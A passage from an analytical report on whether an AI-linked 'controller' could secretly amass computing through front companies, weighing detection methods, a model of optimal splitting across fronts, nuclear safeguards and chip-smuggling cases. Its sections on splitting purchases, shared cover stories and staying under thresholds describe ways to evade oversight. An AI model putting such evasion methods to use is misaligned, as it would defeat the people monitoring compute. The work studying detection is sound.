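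The provider then checks whether any of a customer's suspicious jobs could be parts of a single large run. It adds up jobs that follow one another, as well as simultaneous jobs that exchange more than a certain amount of data. If the combined total or speed is too high, someone inspects the customer. The speed threshold is meant to be so low that a developer who stays under it would need at least three or four years to train a leading model, which would be out of date by then.

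Seferis and Fist argue case by case that the method would flag each form of splitting, but they ran no experiment, so they report no detection rate or count of false alarms. Their argument also depends on conditions that don't fully exist yet, above all that providers verify their customers and share information about large jobs with each other or with a regulator.

In the running example, each front's account has 250 H100s, which perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second at full speed. The account would pass 10²⁴ operations after about 46 days and count as potential training. But it would need nearly 13 years to reach 10²⁶, and it runs at about a quarter of the speed needed to get there in three years. The method's second step adds up jobs by customer, and each front is a different customer, so none of them would trigger an inspection at that step, even though all 400 together could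 perform 10²⁶ operations in 12 days.

Using the accounts one after another would take the controller the same 13 years, since only 250 chips would be working at any time. To finish sooner, the accounts have to run at the same time, and to train one model they have to exchange data. For a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, one full exchange is about 2 terabytes per account. Seferis and Fist cite experiments that cut the traffic 500-fold by exchanging updates less often, but they think even a 1,000-fold cut would leave a large and regular pattern. If a regulator searched for that pattern across all customers and providers, the traffic would link companies that claimed to be unrelated and provide evidence of common control that no company register contains.

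Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method fails if training comes to need almost no exchange of data. They could treat this as a remote possibility when they wrote, because the experiments they cite used only small models and four groups of eight chips. A more immediate gap is that a controller may not need to train anything. Copies of a finished AI system can work on separate tasks while exchanging little more than messages. The fictional Sable's 2,000 GPUs would fit into eight accounts of 250 chips, and the traffic between them might look like traffic between any group of businesses.

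Two of Seferis and Fist's other assumptions look doubtful for small accounts. They expect fewer than ten providers to matter, because few companies can host a leading training run. But a front that needs only 250 chips could rent them from a much smaller company. They also assume that false alarms will be a small burden, because few customers can afford such training. The 20 million H100-equivalents that the industry had sold by the end of 2025 would make up 80,000 blocks of 250, and many of those must be used for training. The thresholds will also need to be lowered over time. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years, and their threshold for a single job would have to serve as the threshold for a leading model.

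### What customer checks would add

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that providers verify anyone who uses computing above a threshold, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. At the time, US cloud companies did not have to verify who rented advanced AI chips. The 2023 executive order sought to require this for foreign customers, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

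Such a check would stop many fraudsters, because a false identity would require a company rather than just an email address. It would also hinder an AI system acting alone. Egan and Heim mention in a footnote that customers should have to be legitimate legal entities partly so that AI agents can't acquire computing for themselves. But the 400 fronts are already legal entities. Their papers would be genuine, and each would use far too little computing to reach a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

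In their submission to the Commerce Department, Heim and Egan recommend two measures against splitting. First, providers would compare customers who come close to the threshold, using a cryptographic technique that reveals only whether the same customer is also a heavy user elsewhere. This would catch a company that spreads its work over several clouds under its own name, but 400 companies with different names would produce no match. Second, providers would report every six months how much computing they had rented to each region. A sudden rise in small-scale use from one country might be a warning even if every account looked innocent. But the controller's fronts are in a dozen countries, and 100,000 chips are about 0.5 percent of the 20 million sold, so the rise in each country could easily be mistaken for ordinary growth.

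### Where money becomes things

The main reason to expect hidden wealth to be easier to build up than hidden equipment is that the controller must eventually buy chips, land or machine tools from someone who has them. It can move money through any number of accounts first, but the seller can still ask what the equipment is for, inspect the building or refuse to sell.

The law covers this point less closely than it covers banks. FinCEN tried to make real estate professionals report the beneficial owners, method of payment and source of funds when residential property is transferred to companies and trusts. A federal court in Texas struck the rule down on 19 March (Vetri and Stapp, 2026, *How Courts Are Clashing Over FinCEN Real Estate Rule*). Best Law Firms' *Texas Court Axes FinCEN's Anti-Money Laundering Rule* gives FinCEN's estimate that the rule would apply to 800,000 to 850,000 transactions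 a year and cost $428 million to $690 million in its first year. That is about $500 to $900 per transaction, which is small beside the price of a house but enough to make opponents fight the rule. The rule would not have covered a warehouse or factory site in any case.

The remaining safeguard is the seller's own checks, but a seller loses money by turning a customer away. If the front's papers are in order and the amount is unremarkable, the sale will probably go through. The smuggling record is the place to look for how often this happens with chips. After the sale, the seller's information soon goes out of date because the buyer can move the goods.

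The conversion point also offers less protection when the controller has less to convert. A controller that relies on persuasion, bribery and hacking might convert almost nothing, since people will accept money directly, or it might rent what it needs for a few months without taking delivery of a machine. A controller building an industrial base to match a state's would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars with thousands of suppliers, some of which make goods that hardly anyone else buys.

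The controller can also choose when to spend its money on machines. Since money costs nothing to hold, it could save quietly for years and buy everything at the end. If it rented computing, the rest of the world might get a few days' warning. But factories and power stations take years to build, so a controller that needs them has to start spending long before it is strong enough to defend what it has bought.

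## Does splitting a purchase lower the chance of discovery?

A controller buying machines has to decide how many front companies to use. Using more makes each order smaller and less noticeable, but it also adds companies that someone might investigate. A simple model shows when splitting the purchase lowers the overall chance of discovery.

Suppose the controller splits Q chips equally among N fronts, and investigators have a chance p of discovering any given front over the life of the scheme. This chance depends on the size of the front, Q/N. If the fronts have nothing in common, the chance that all of them escape discovery is (1 − p)ᴺ, and the chance that investigators find at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

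If a controller spreads 100,000 H100s across 100 sites of 1,000 chips each, and each site has a 1% risk of discovery, the chance that at least one is discovered is about 63%. If the same chips are split among 1,000 sites of 100 each and the risk per site falls tenfold, to 0.1%, the chance is still about 63%, so the extra 900 companies don't help the controller. If the risk per site falls a hundredfold, to 0.01%, the chance drops to about 10%.

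When p is small, the chance of discovery depends almost entirely on N × p, the expected number of discoveries. Suppose p is proportional to the size of the front raised to the power a, so that p = c × (Q/N)ᵃ for some constant c. The expected number of discoveries is then c × Qᵃ × N¹⁻ᵃ. Splitting lowers this number only if a is greater than 1. If a equals 1, splitting makes no difference, as when auditors pick chips at random from a world register and visit whoever holds them. If a is less than 1, splitting makes discovery more likely.

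For very large sites, a is probably well above 1. Scher and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, consider data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents hard to hide, so putting all the chips in one place would be a poor choice. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that searches satellite images for data centres. It found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a very small sample, but if detection does fall that steeply with size, splitting would greatly reduce the chance of discovery by satellite. A reporting threshold also favours splitting, because an order just below it is much less likely to be discovered than one just above.

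### The risk that each front adds

Some risks of discovery are no smaller for a small front company. Even a company with ten chips needs a landlord, a tax return, an electrician and someone on site, and any of these can lead to its discovery. Baker and colleagues expect whistleblower programmes to remain useful even when AI development is spread over fairly small clusters.

If each front also carries a fixed risk f, the expected number of discoveries becomes f × N + c × Qᵃ × N¹⁻ᵃ. The first term rises with every new front, and the second falls if a is above 1. The table gives the chance of at least one discovery for the 100,000 chips, assuming a size-related risk of 1% for a front with 1,000 chips. All the risks are invented for illustration.

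| Fronts | Chips in each | a = ½ | a = 1 | a = 2 | a = 2, plus a fixed risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 63% | 63% | 63% | 64% |
| 400 | 250 | 87% | 63% | 22% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 96% | 63% | 10% | 18% |
| 10,000 | 10 | over 99% | 63% | 1% | 64% |

In the last column, going from 1,000 fronts to 10,000 takes the controller back to where it started. Setting the derivative of the formula to zero gives the best number of fronts:

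N* = Q × [(a − 1) × c / f]^(1/a)

At the best number of fronts, the size-related risk of each front equals f/(a − 1), where f is the fixed risk of a front existing at all. With a = 2, the total risk is therefore lowest when a front's size adds as much risk as its existence. If the fixed risk is 0.01%, the best number is 1,000 fronts. At 0.1%, it falls to about 316, with a 47% chance of discovery, and at 1% it falls to 100, with an 87% chance. A fixed risk of 0.01% seems optimistic for a company that has to run servers for years.

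The best size for a front, Q/N*, doesn't depend on Q. A controller who wants a million chips instead of 100,000 would therefore do best with ten times as many fronts of the same size, and would expect ten times as many discoveries. With the 0.01% fixed risk, the chance of at least one discovery rises from 18% to 86%. Splitting can lower the risk per chip only to a certain point, so the overall risk still grows with the total number of chips. This supports the view that large purchases are hard to hide, although how large they must be depends on risks that are difficult to measure.

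Time also raises the chance of discovery. If the percentages are risks per year and the controller has to hold the chips for five years, the chance with 1,000 fronts is 63% instead of 18%.

### When one front leads to another

If the 1,000 fronts are unconnected, the discovery of one may not matter much, because the controller loses 100 chips and keeps the other 99,900. On the figures above, its average loss is 20 chips. If instead the discovery of any front leads investigators to all the others, the controller has an 18% chance of losing all 100,000 chips, an average loss of about 18,000.

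Real fronts are likely to fall somewhere in between. They may share a supplier, a server design, a registration agent or a habit of ordering on the same day of the month. If each discovered front has a chance q of exposing any other given front, it leads on average to q × (N − 1) more, where N is the number of fronts. The investigation will usually end after a few fronts if that number is below 1, but it can expose much of the network if the number is above 1. The threshold is a q of about 1% for 100 fronts and 0.1% for 1,000. A controller who uses 1,000 fronts instead of 100 therefore has to make each link ten times less likely to be exposed, and has to do so for about 500,000 pairs of companies instead of about 5,000.

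Shared features can also protect a controller. Suppose 100 fronts all tell sellers the same story about visual effects, and there is a 1% chance that the sellers learn to recognise it. Either all the fronts are discovered or none are, so the chance of any discovery is 1%, compared with 63% if each front independently had a 1% chance of being discovered. The average number of discoveries is the same in both cases, but with a shared story they all come at once. This would suit a controller whose plan would fail after a single discovery better than one who can tolerate small losses.

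### The total stays the same

The controller's purchase totals 100,000 chips drawing about 100 megawatts, whether it is split across 100 sites or 1,000. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) recommends tracking chips rather than data centres, partly because small, scattered clusters each use too little power to be found reliably.

A material balance shows a loss only if the total missing is larger than the balance's uncertainty. Nuclear inspectors have decades of experience with this problem, because plutonium passes through reprocessing plants as liquid and powder, which nobody can measure exactly. *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy* (Avenhaus and Zamir, 1994) sets out the calculation. Inspectors take the stock at the start of a period, add what came in and subtract what went out, which gives the amount that should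 be there. They then subtract the amount they measure at the end, and the difference is the "material unaccounted for", or MUF.

With perfect measurements and no theft, material unaccounted for (MUF) would be zero. Measurement errors make it vary around zero with a standard deviation σ, so inspectors need a threshold for raising the alarm. If they accept false alarms 5% of the time, the threshold is about 1.64σ. When an amount M is missing, the chance of an alarm is Φ(M/σ − 1.64), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A loss of one σ sets off the alarm only 26% of the time. The loss must reach 3.29σ for the chance of an alarm to be 95%.

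A large plant can lose a lot of plutonium before inspectors can be confident of detecting the loss. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, cites an estimate by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for Rokkasho, a Japanese plant designed to reprocess 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Miller estimated that, with a measurement error of 1% and one stocktaking a year, a loss would have to reach 246 kilograms before inspectors could be 95% confident of detecting it. That is more than 30 times the 8 kilograms of plutonium that the International Atomic Energy Agency defines as a "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive.

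Miller's figures imply a σ of about 75 kilograms, so stealing a single significant quantity would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5% to about 6%. These are design figures, since Japan has repeatedly postponed the plant's completion, according to nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026).

### Taking a little at a time

A thief at such a plant could also split the theft over time. The IAEA's safeguards glossary distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which someone takes a significant quantity at once, from protracted diversion, in which someone takes small amounts that add up to a significant quantity. It also lists "diversion into MUF" as a method of concealment, in which the thief hides the loss within the measurement error.

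Avenhaus and Zamir present a theorem about how an inspector should respond to a thief who spreads a theft over 12 months so that no single month looks wrong. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the thief chooses the hardest pattern to detect, the inspector should ignore the monthly pattern and test the sum of all 12 balances. Each month's closing stock is the next month's opening stock, so the errors in the intermediate stocktakings cancel out in the sum. The chance of detection then depends only on the total taken and the uncertainty of the sum, so the thief gains nothing by rearranging the monthly amounts.

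The theorem needs only a set of readings with normal errors and a fixed total, so the readings could come from 12 regions instead of 12 months. This makes the result relevant to a controller who buys through many fronts. But the theorem also assumes that the time of detection doesn't matter. Avenhaus and Zamir drop this assumption later in the paper, and the inspector may then need to raise an alarm before all the readings are in. Timing would matter a great deal in a takeover, because detection is of little use once the controller can defend itself.

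Adding up several years of measurements makes theft easier to detect if the errors are random. A thief who takes 75 kilograms a year from a plant like Rokkasho has taken 300 kilograms after four years, while the random error has only doubled, so the chance of an alarm rises from 26% to 64%. But a badly calibrated instrument is wrong in the same direction every year, so its accumulated error grows as fast as the theft.

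Japan's smaller plant at Tokai had a discrepancy that built up over decades. Dawn reported in January 2003 that the plant had extracted 6,890 kilograms of plutonium since 1977, 206 kilograms less than originally estimated. An official blamed mostly measurement problems and miscalculation. According to Lyman, Japan later accounted for 147 kilograms as waste, radioactive decay and plutonium stuck in the fuel's metal casings, which left 59 kilograms. He questions how anyone could have calculated such precise figures. Even 59 kilograms is about seven significant quantities. CNIC's *Data*, a note on Japan's plutonium stocks, warns that a MUF below 8 kilograms in any one year may exceed that amount when added up over several years.

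At a fuel factory on the same site, the MUF had reached about 69 kilograms by 1994. Much of it was powder stuck inside the equipment, but the instrument for measuring this powder had an uncertainty of about 15%, or roughly 10 kilograms. The IAEA could not use those measurements alone to rule out the theft of a significant quantity. It asked the operator to cut open the equipment, and the operator refused until a campaign group made the dispute public. The clean-up cost $100 million and reduced the MUF to less than 10 kilograms in 1996.

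A leak at Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, is a rare test of detection in which the size of the loss is known. A broken pipe spilled liquid containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium inside the plant, and nobody noticed for eight months. The material accountants then saw the anomaly before any safety instrument gave a warning, and confirming the leak took another month. Nobody was trying to hide this loss, so a deliberately hidden one could probably go unnoticed for longer.

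### Would missing chips show up in the same way?

An accounting of the world's 20.2 million AI chips with the same 1% error as a reprocessing plant's would have a standard deviation of about 200,000 chips. The controller's 100,000 chips would set off the alarm about one time in eight. Detecting them reliably would require an error of about 0.15%, far below the share of chips that public sources can't trace today.

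Chips are easier to count than plutonium because they are separate objects that a manufacturer can number, so the error could in principle be close to zero. But a diverted kilogram of plutonium is missing from the plant, whereas each front can show an inspector all 100 of its chips and the invoice for them. The count then matches the records, as it does when an AI system takes over its owner's servers. The fronts also pay their electricity bills, so the 100 megawatts appear as ordinary sales, equal to about 0.3% of Britain's average generation even if every site is in Britain.

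The total therefore reveals the scheme if the fronts hide their chips, or if inspectors ask who is behind each owner as well as where the chips are.

### Adding up many weak signals

Investigators can also look for small oddities in many places at once. The statistician John Tukey told a story about a young psychologist who ran 250 tests and reported that 11 were significant at the 5% level. A senior colleague pointed out that chance alone should have produced 12.5. Tukey's remedy, which he called higher criticism, was to test whether the number of significant results is itself surprising. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) builds on this idea. In Tukey's test, a score of 2 or more suggests a real effect somewhere among the tests. The psychologist's 11 significant results score −0.4, and 20 would have scored 2.2.

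Donoho and Jin repeat this calculation at every significance level up to some maximum and take the highest score. One use they suggest is detecting covert radio messages that slightly raise the power on a few unknown frequencies. Finding fronts among ordinary businesses is a similar problem.

Suppose an analyst has the electricity records of a million businesses and scores each by how many standard deviations its use is from the norm for its type. Suppose also that a site with 100 chips scores 2 on average, and that the score is proportional to the number of chips.

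With 100 sites of 1,000 chips, each site scores about 20 and stands out. With 1,000 sites of 100 chips, each front scores only 2 on average, which is unremarkable because about 23,000 innocent businesses score above 2. But only about 1,350 innocent businesses should score above 3 by chance, give or take 37, and the fronts add nearly 160. That excess is more than four times the normal variation, so the analyst can be confident that chance doesn't explain it, but can't identify any single front. About one in ten of the businesses above 3 would be a front, so visiting them might soon reveal one.

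With 10,000 sites of 10 chips, the average score is only 0.2. The fronts add about 12 businesses to the 1,350, too few to distinguish from chance variation. The sum of all the scores is still a weak clue. The fronts add 2,000 to it however the controller splits the chips, while chance moves it by about 1,000 either way.

Donoho and Jin also calculate where detection becomes impossible. Suppose a share n^(−β) of n tests are odd, each by √(2r ln n) standard deviations. For β between ½ and ¾, detection is possible only if r is greater than β − ½. For rarer cases, r must be greater than (1 − √(1 − β))². Higher criticism works everywhere above this boundary, and the analyst needn't know how many odd cases there are or how odd they are. For 100 fronts among a million businesses, β is ⅔ and the boundary is about 2.1 standard deviations per front. But the theorem describes the limit as n grows, and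 with only a million businesses the fronts would need to score nearer 3.

### Hiding data in many pictures

Computer scientists have studied the hider's side of this problem too. Steganography means concealing a message inside an innocent-looking file, such as a photograph. In *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* (2006), Ker imagines a criminal with a hard disk full of pictures who must choose between hiding a little data in each and filling a few completely. An investigator checks each picture with an imperfect detector and combines the readings.

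The best way to divide hidden data among pictures depends on how the investigator combines the readings. If the investigator counts the pictures with a positive reading, the criminal should fill a few completely, because a full picture counts only once. If the investigator averages the readings, the choice makes no difference. If the investigator compares how likely the readings are with and without hidden data, the criminal should spread a small message thinly but concentrate a large one. Ker tested the methods on 14,000 photographs, and the results largely matched the theory. A controller faces a similar choice. Many small front companies work well against a threshold on order size, but badly against an agency that investigates a fixed share of all new companies.

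Ker also found that the amount of data someone can safely hide usually grows only with the square root of the number of files. If the same rule held for purchases, a fourfold increase in the number of ordinary businesses would let a controller hide twice as many chips. As the AI industry grew, a controller could therefore hide more chips, but they would be a smaller share of the industry's total.

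The comparison with purchasing fails in several places. The statistical tests require a good description of what is normal. Ker found that pooled tests produce many false alarms if the detector scores innocent pictures even slightly too high, and that this bias varies with the type of picture. In the electricity example, the fronts raise the average score by only 0.002 standard deviations. An equally small error in the forecast for ordinary businesses would look the same as 100,000 hidden chips, and nobody can forecast electricity use that accurately while companies everywhere are installing new computers. Counting the scores above 3 is less sensitive to such an error, but it requires knowing how many innocent businesses score that high.

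Donoho and Jin's basic theory also assumes independent tests, but a heatwave or a new chip model changes the electricity use of thousands of businesses at once. Statisticians have since adapted higher criticism to correlated noise, and *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) lists some of this work. The analyst would still have to know how the businesses' electricity use is correlated.

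Ker's investigator has also seized the whole hard disk, whereas no single office holds the records of all the fronts. An analyst who sees only a tenth of the businesses, including a tenth of the fronts, has a signal about a third as strong as one who sees them all.

Other differences favour the investigators. Every new front adds the fixed risk from staff and landlords, whereas the criminal already owns the pictures and can use one more at no extra risk. Investigators can also follow up a weak signal by visiting the premises, asking for accounts or questioning an employee, any of which can turn a score of 2 into a much stronger reason for suspicion.

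## How many AI chips can be bought through front companies?

The closest real test of these calculations is the smuggling of AI chips into China. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Smugglers responded by buying Nvidia chips through companies in other countries and shipping them to China. Epoch AI's median estimate is that they had smuggled in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's AI computing power and roughly a third of China's.

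The 660,000 H100-equivalents were about 466,000 physical chips, because many were Nvidia's newer B200s. Epoch AI's figures imply that each B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s, so the controller in the running example could replace 100,000 H100s with about 40,000 B200s, or 100 for each of the 400 fronts.

By these figures, smugglers have moved several times as many chips as the controller wants. But whether a single buyer could get enough unnoticed depends on how the smuggled chips were bought and how much of the trade investigators have found.

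### How Epoch AI made the estimate

Epoch AI estimated the flow in two ways. The first estimates how many chips leave legitimate supply chains outside China. Epoch AI collected allegations from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025, covering 12 cases and about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then increased it to allow for undetected smuggling. The median estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents.

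The scaling depends on the share of smuggled computing power that has been discovered. Epoch AI assumes a median of 25% and a range of 10% to 80%, although one of its notes gives 60% as the top of the range. Nobody has measured this rate for chips. Epoch AI based its assumption on the detection rates it estimates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It expects a higher rate for chips than for drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender can reveal earlier shipments.

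The estimate of total smuggling depends heavily on the share that investigators are assumed to have found. For the two largest cases, Epoch AI counts between half and all of the alleged amount for Supermicro and between none and all of it for Megaspeed. A rough calculation that takes the middle of each range and adds the other ten cases gives about 190,000 H100-equivalents, or 150,000 after a 20% discount for inaccurate reporting. If investigators have found 25% of the smuggling, the true total is about 610,000. If they have found 10%, it is 1.5 million, and if they have found 80%, it is 190,000. Epoch AI's own interval for this method runs from 180,000 to 1.6 million, so the detection rate alone can account for nearly all of the uncertainty.

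The second method estimates sales inside China, where brokers can sell the chips legally and so advertise for customers. Epoch AI multiplies the number of brokers by the chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 brokers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, with middle values of about 75 brokers and 1,600 chips each. It then adds an allowance for chips that buyers import without a broker. This method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

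Epoch AI averages the two results, giving more weight to the first, which makes the final interval narrower than either original interval. Averaging reduces uncertainty only if the two methods have different errors. Epoch AI acknowledges that some of the same chips probably appear in both estimates, so the final interval may be too narrow.

Other estimates are similar. Grunewald and Fist, at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch AI puts the figure for that year at 169,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. However, the ChinaTalk estimate builds on the CNAS one, and Epoch AI took its vendor ranges from CNAS, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the three studies were independent.

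### Two cases make up most of the allegations

Supermicro and Megaspeed account for about 250,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list, or 89%. The other ten cases range from six chips, which a college student allegedly smuggled, to 10,000.

Super Micro Computer (Supermicro) is a Californian company that builds AI servers. US prosecutors allege that its co-founder Wally Liaw, sales manager Steven Chang and contractor Willy Sun conspired to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. They say a company in Southeast Asia placed the orders and brokers sent most of the servers on. According to the indictment, as quoted by Epoch AI, the Southeast Asian company "did not have the capacity to store or use" everything it was buying. Prosecutors explicitly allege in the indictment that $510 million worth of servers reached China.

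Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in 2027, while Chang remains at large, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro itself.

If the allegations are true, the front had help from people inside the seller. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes another case, in which prosecutors allege that three outsiders invented buyers in Thailand and tried to order 750 servers for $170 million. A company's compliance checks stopped the purchase, and an attempt to buy another 500 servers also failed. One of the men allegedly boasted in a group chat that he had faked a company's documents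 weeks earlier. A large order from an unknown company is therefore risky, but much less so if someone at the seller wants it to go through.

The case against Megaspeed is less certain. About 50,000 of the Singapore company's Nvidia processors are unaccounted for, which Epoch AI converts to 111,000 H100-equivalents. US officials say that they began investigating the company in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, and that Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that a criminal investigation is under way. Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed offences over suspected false declarations, but they are still investigating the company and six other people. Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

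On 23 November 2026, the US Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its Entity List, a trade blacklist (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). It also listed six other companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand at the same time, four of which don't have "Megaspeed" in their names. The rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but doesn't say that any took place, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). Malaysia is investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary re-exported hardware it had imported, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Until one of these inquiries establishes where the chips went, it remains possible that almost 40% of the alleged total wasn't smuggled.

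Prosecutors are also pursuing smaller cases. In November, Singapore charged a fifth person in a fraud case over 917 servers, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people in August and allege that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips entered China, EconoTimes reports.

### Do large fronts dominate, or are they just easier to find?

The list of cases contains only smuggling that someone has noticed. If investigators notice large fronts more often than small ones, the list will overstate the share of chips that large fronts handle.

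The table below shows how large this effect could be. It uses the rough calculation above, in which the two largest cases account for about 130,000 H100-equivalents and the other ten for 23,000. The detection rates are invented.

| Share found in the two largest cases' class | Share found among smaller fronts | Implied total | Smaller fronts' share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 610,000 | 15% |
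| 50% | 5% | 710,000 | 64% |
| 80% | 2% | 1.3 million | 88% |

All three totals lie within Epoch AI's interval, so the same allegations are consistent with nearly all of the trade going either through a few giant fronts or through small fronts.

Reports of small chip sales inside China don't show whether small fronts imported the chips. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors advertising them, many with only dozens in stock. The New York Times found nearly 100 shops, and one vendor told the paper that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. These are sales to the final customers. A single importer could have supplied many of the shops, and Epoch AI doesn't know how much of the distributors' stock came from large schemes.

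The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of AI chips entered China between April and July 2025, and that a single reseller, Gate of the Era, handled about $400 million of that. The vendor counts suggest that the trade runs through roughly a hundred sellers, most of which move hundreds or thousands of chips a year, while a few handle far more. Large operations therefore probably carry much of the volume. This is weaker evidence about buyers who never resell chips, because reporters found the vendors through their advertisements.

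Smugglers also have commercial reasons to prefer one large front to many small ones. Each new company costs money and adds people who might talk, while a supplier who is already cooperating can ship thousands of servers to the same address. A smuggler may accept being caught eventually, because by then most of the chips will have gone to customers. A controller who has to keep the chips would lose far more if discovered, so they have more reason to pay for extra fronts.

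### Inspections of large buyers

The order that triggered Nvidia's mandatory inspection, for about 2,400 chips, is the clearest example of a large purchase attracting attention. A broker who called himself William was arranging it for a Chinese electrical appliance company, and Nvidia's staff wanted to ensure that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI excludes schemes known to have failed but counts all 2,400 of these chips, so the inspection apparently didn't prevent the smuggling. The case doesn't show how large an order must be to trigger an inspection, and 250 chips might be enough.

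Inspectors can also be deceived. Supermicro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at the front's premises in August 2025, but prosecutors allege that the real servers had already gone to China and that the team saw non-working dummies. If each server was supposed to hold eight chips, the dummies stood in for about 17,000 chips. In December, according to the indictment as described by EconoTimes, a recording captured Sun and others using a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers the day before a Commerce Department inspection. Sun then allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant and answered the inspectors' questions.

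The controller's fronts wouldn't need dummies or false stickers, because their chips would match their invoices.

### What trade and company records reveal

Small shipments can be traced when someone describes them accurately. C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, or an average of $268,000 each, roughly the price of one eight-chip server. At $30,000 a chip, that is about 450 chips, around a thousandth of the number that Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved.

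C4ADS counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly, and it says its findings almost certainly understate the trade. Smugglers can list chips as something else. In one case, Houston prosecutors allege that people at a warehouse removed Nvidia's markings and relabelled the goods with a brand that doesn't exist.

A buyer can also hide a small purchase inside a large one, which is the reverse of structuring. Procurement records show that the universities that acquired 56 restricted chips often bought them in large orders covering many products and vendors, according to C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026). This method could suit a controller who already had influence over a hospital group or a telecoms company, because a few servers would attract little attention in a large equipment budget.

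Analysts have had to search many documents to find these purchases. C4ADS went through more than 100,000 documents for a New York Times investigation. Costello (2026), at the data company WireScreen, analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and traced 374 companies involved in buying Nvidia chips, including shell companies. But many of the notices openly named the Nvidia products on official procurement channels. The buyers had little reason to hide from their own government because they were breaking American but not Chinese rules.

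Company registers were less useful. C4ADS traced Megaspeed's ownership and found a network of beneficial owners who "may have ties" to China. Its ownership was still uncertain, even though Megaspeed had imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware and was already under investigation. An investigator would have far less reason to trace the ownership of a visual-effects studio with 250 chips.

### Where the comparison with smuggling breaks down

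In one respect, the smuggling figures make concealment look easier than it would be. A smuggler's front may need to last only until the final shipment leaves, because smugglers scatter the chips among many owners, who can use them openly in China. The controller's fronts have to last for years, through tax returns, staff changes and broken equipment.

In other ways, the smuggling evidence makes buying chips through front companies look harder than it would be. Smugglers have to get chips across a border that American investigators are watching. A front company that buys chips for use in the United States or Europe need not export anything to a restricted country, so investigators may have no reason to look at it. Smugglers also have to find customers, and the advertisements they post make up half of Epoch AI's evidence. A controller buying chips for its own use doesn't have to advertise.

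The record contains strong allegations that one company acquired tens of thousands of chips with help from insiders at the seller, and many reports of purchases in the hundreds or low thousands. It contains no case of one owner secretly collecting 100,000 chips through hundreds of small companies. Perhaps nobody has tried, since smugglers have no use for such an arrangement. A successful attempt would not be in the record anyway.

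### How many chips have no known owner?

Another approach is to estimate how much of the world's stock of chips a hidden owner could hold. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These five companies would then own about 14.3 million of the 20.2 million chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's count. That count is almost certainly in H100-equivalents, not physical chips, because Epoch AI's total for the end of 2025 is about 20 million H100-equivalents.

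The other owners together have about 5.9 million chips, including roughly 3.4 million that Koopmanschap and Barten attribute to smaller firms and unknown owners. Most of those 3.4 million probably belong to ordinary businesses that nobody has tried to list.

The 3.4 million chips held by smaller and unknown owners probably include smuggled ones, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the database behind these figures, leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese total. If smugglers moved 660,000 chips, those would be about a fifth of the 3.4 million. But the interval around the smuggling estimate is 1.3 million chips wide, 13 times the controller's whole stock of 100,000, so an analyst who subtracted smuggled chips from the 3.4 million could not tell whether another 100,000 were missing.

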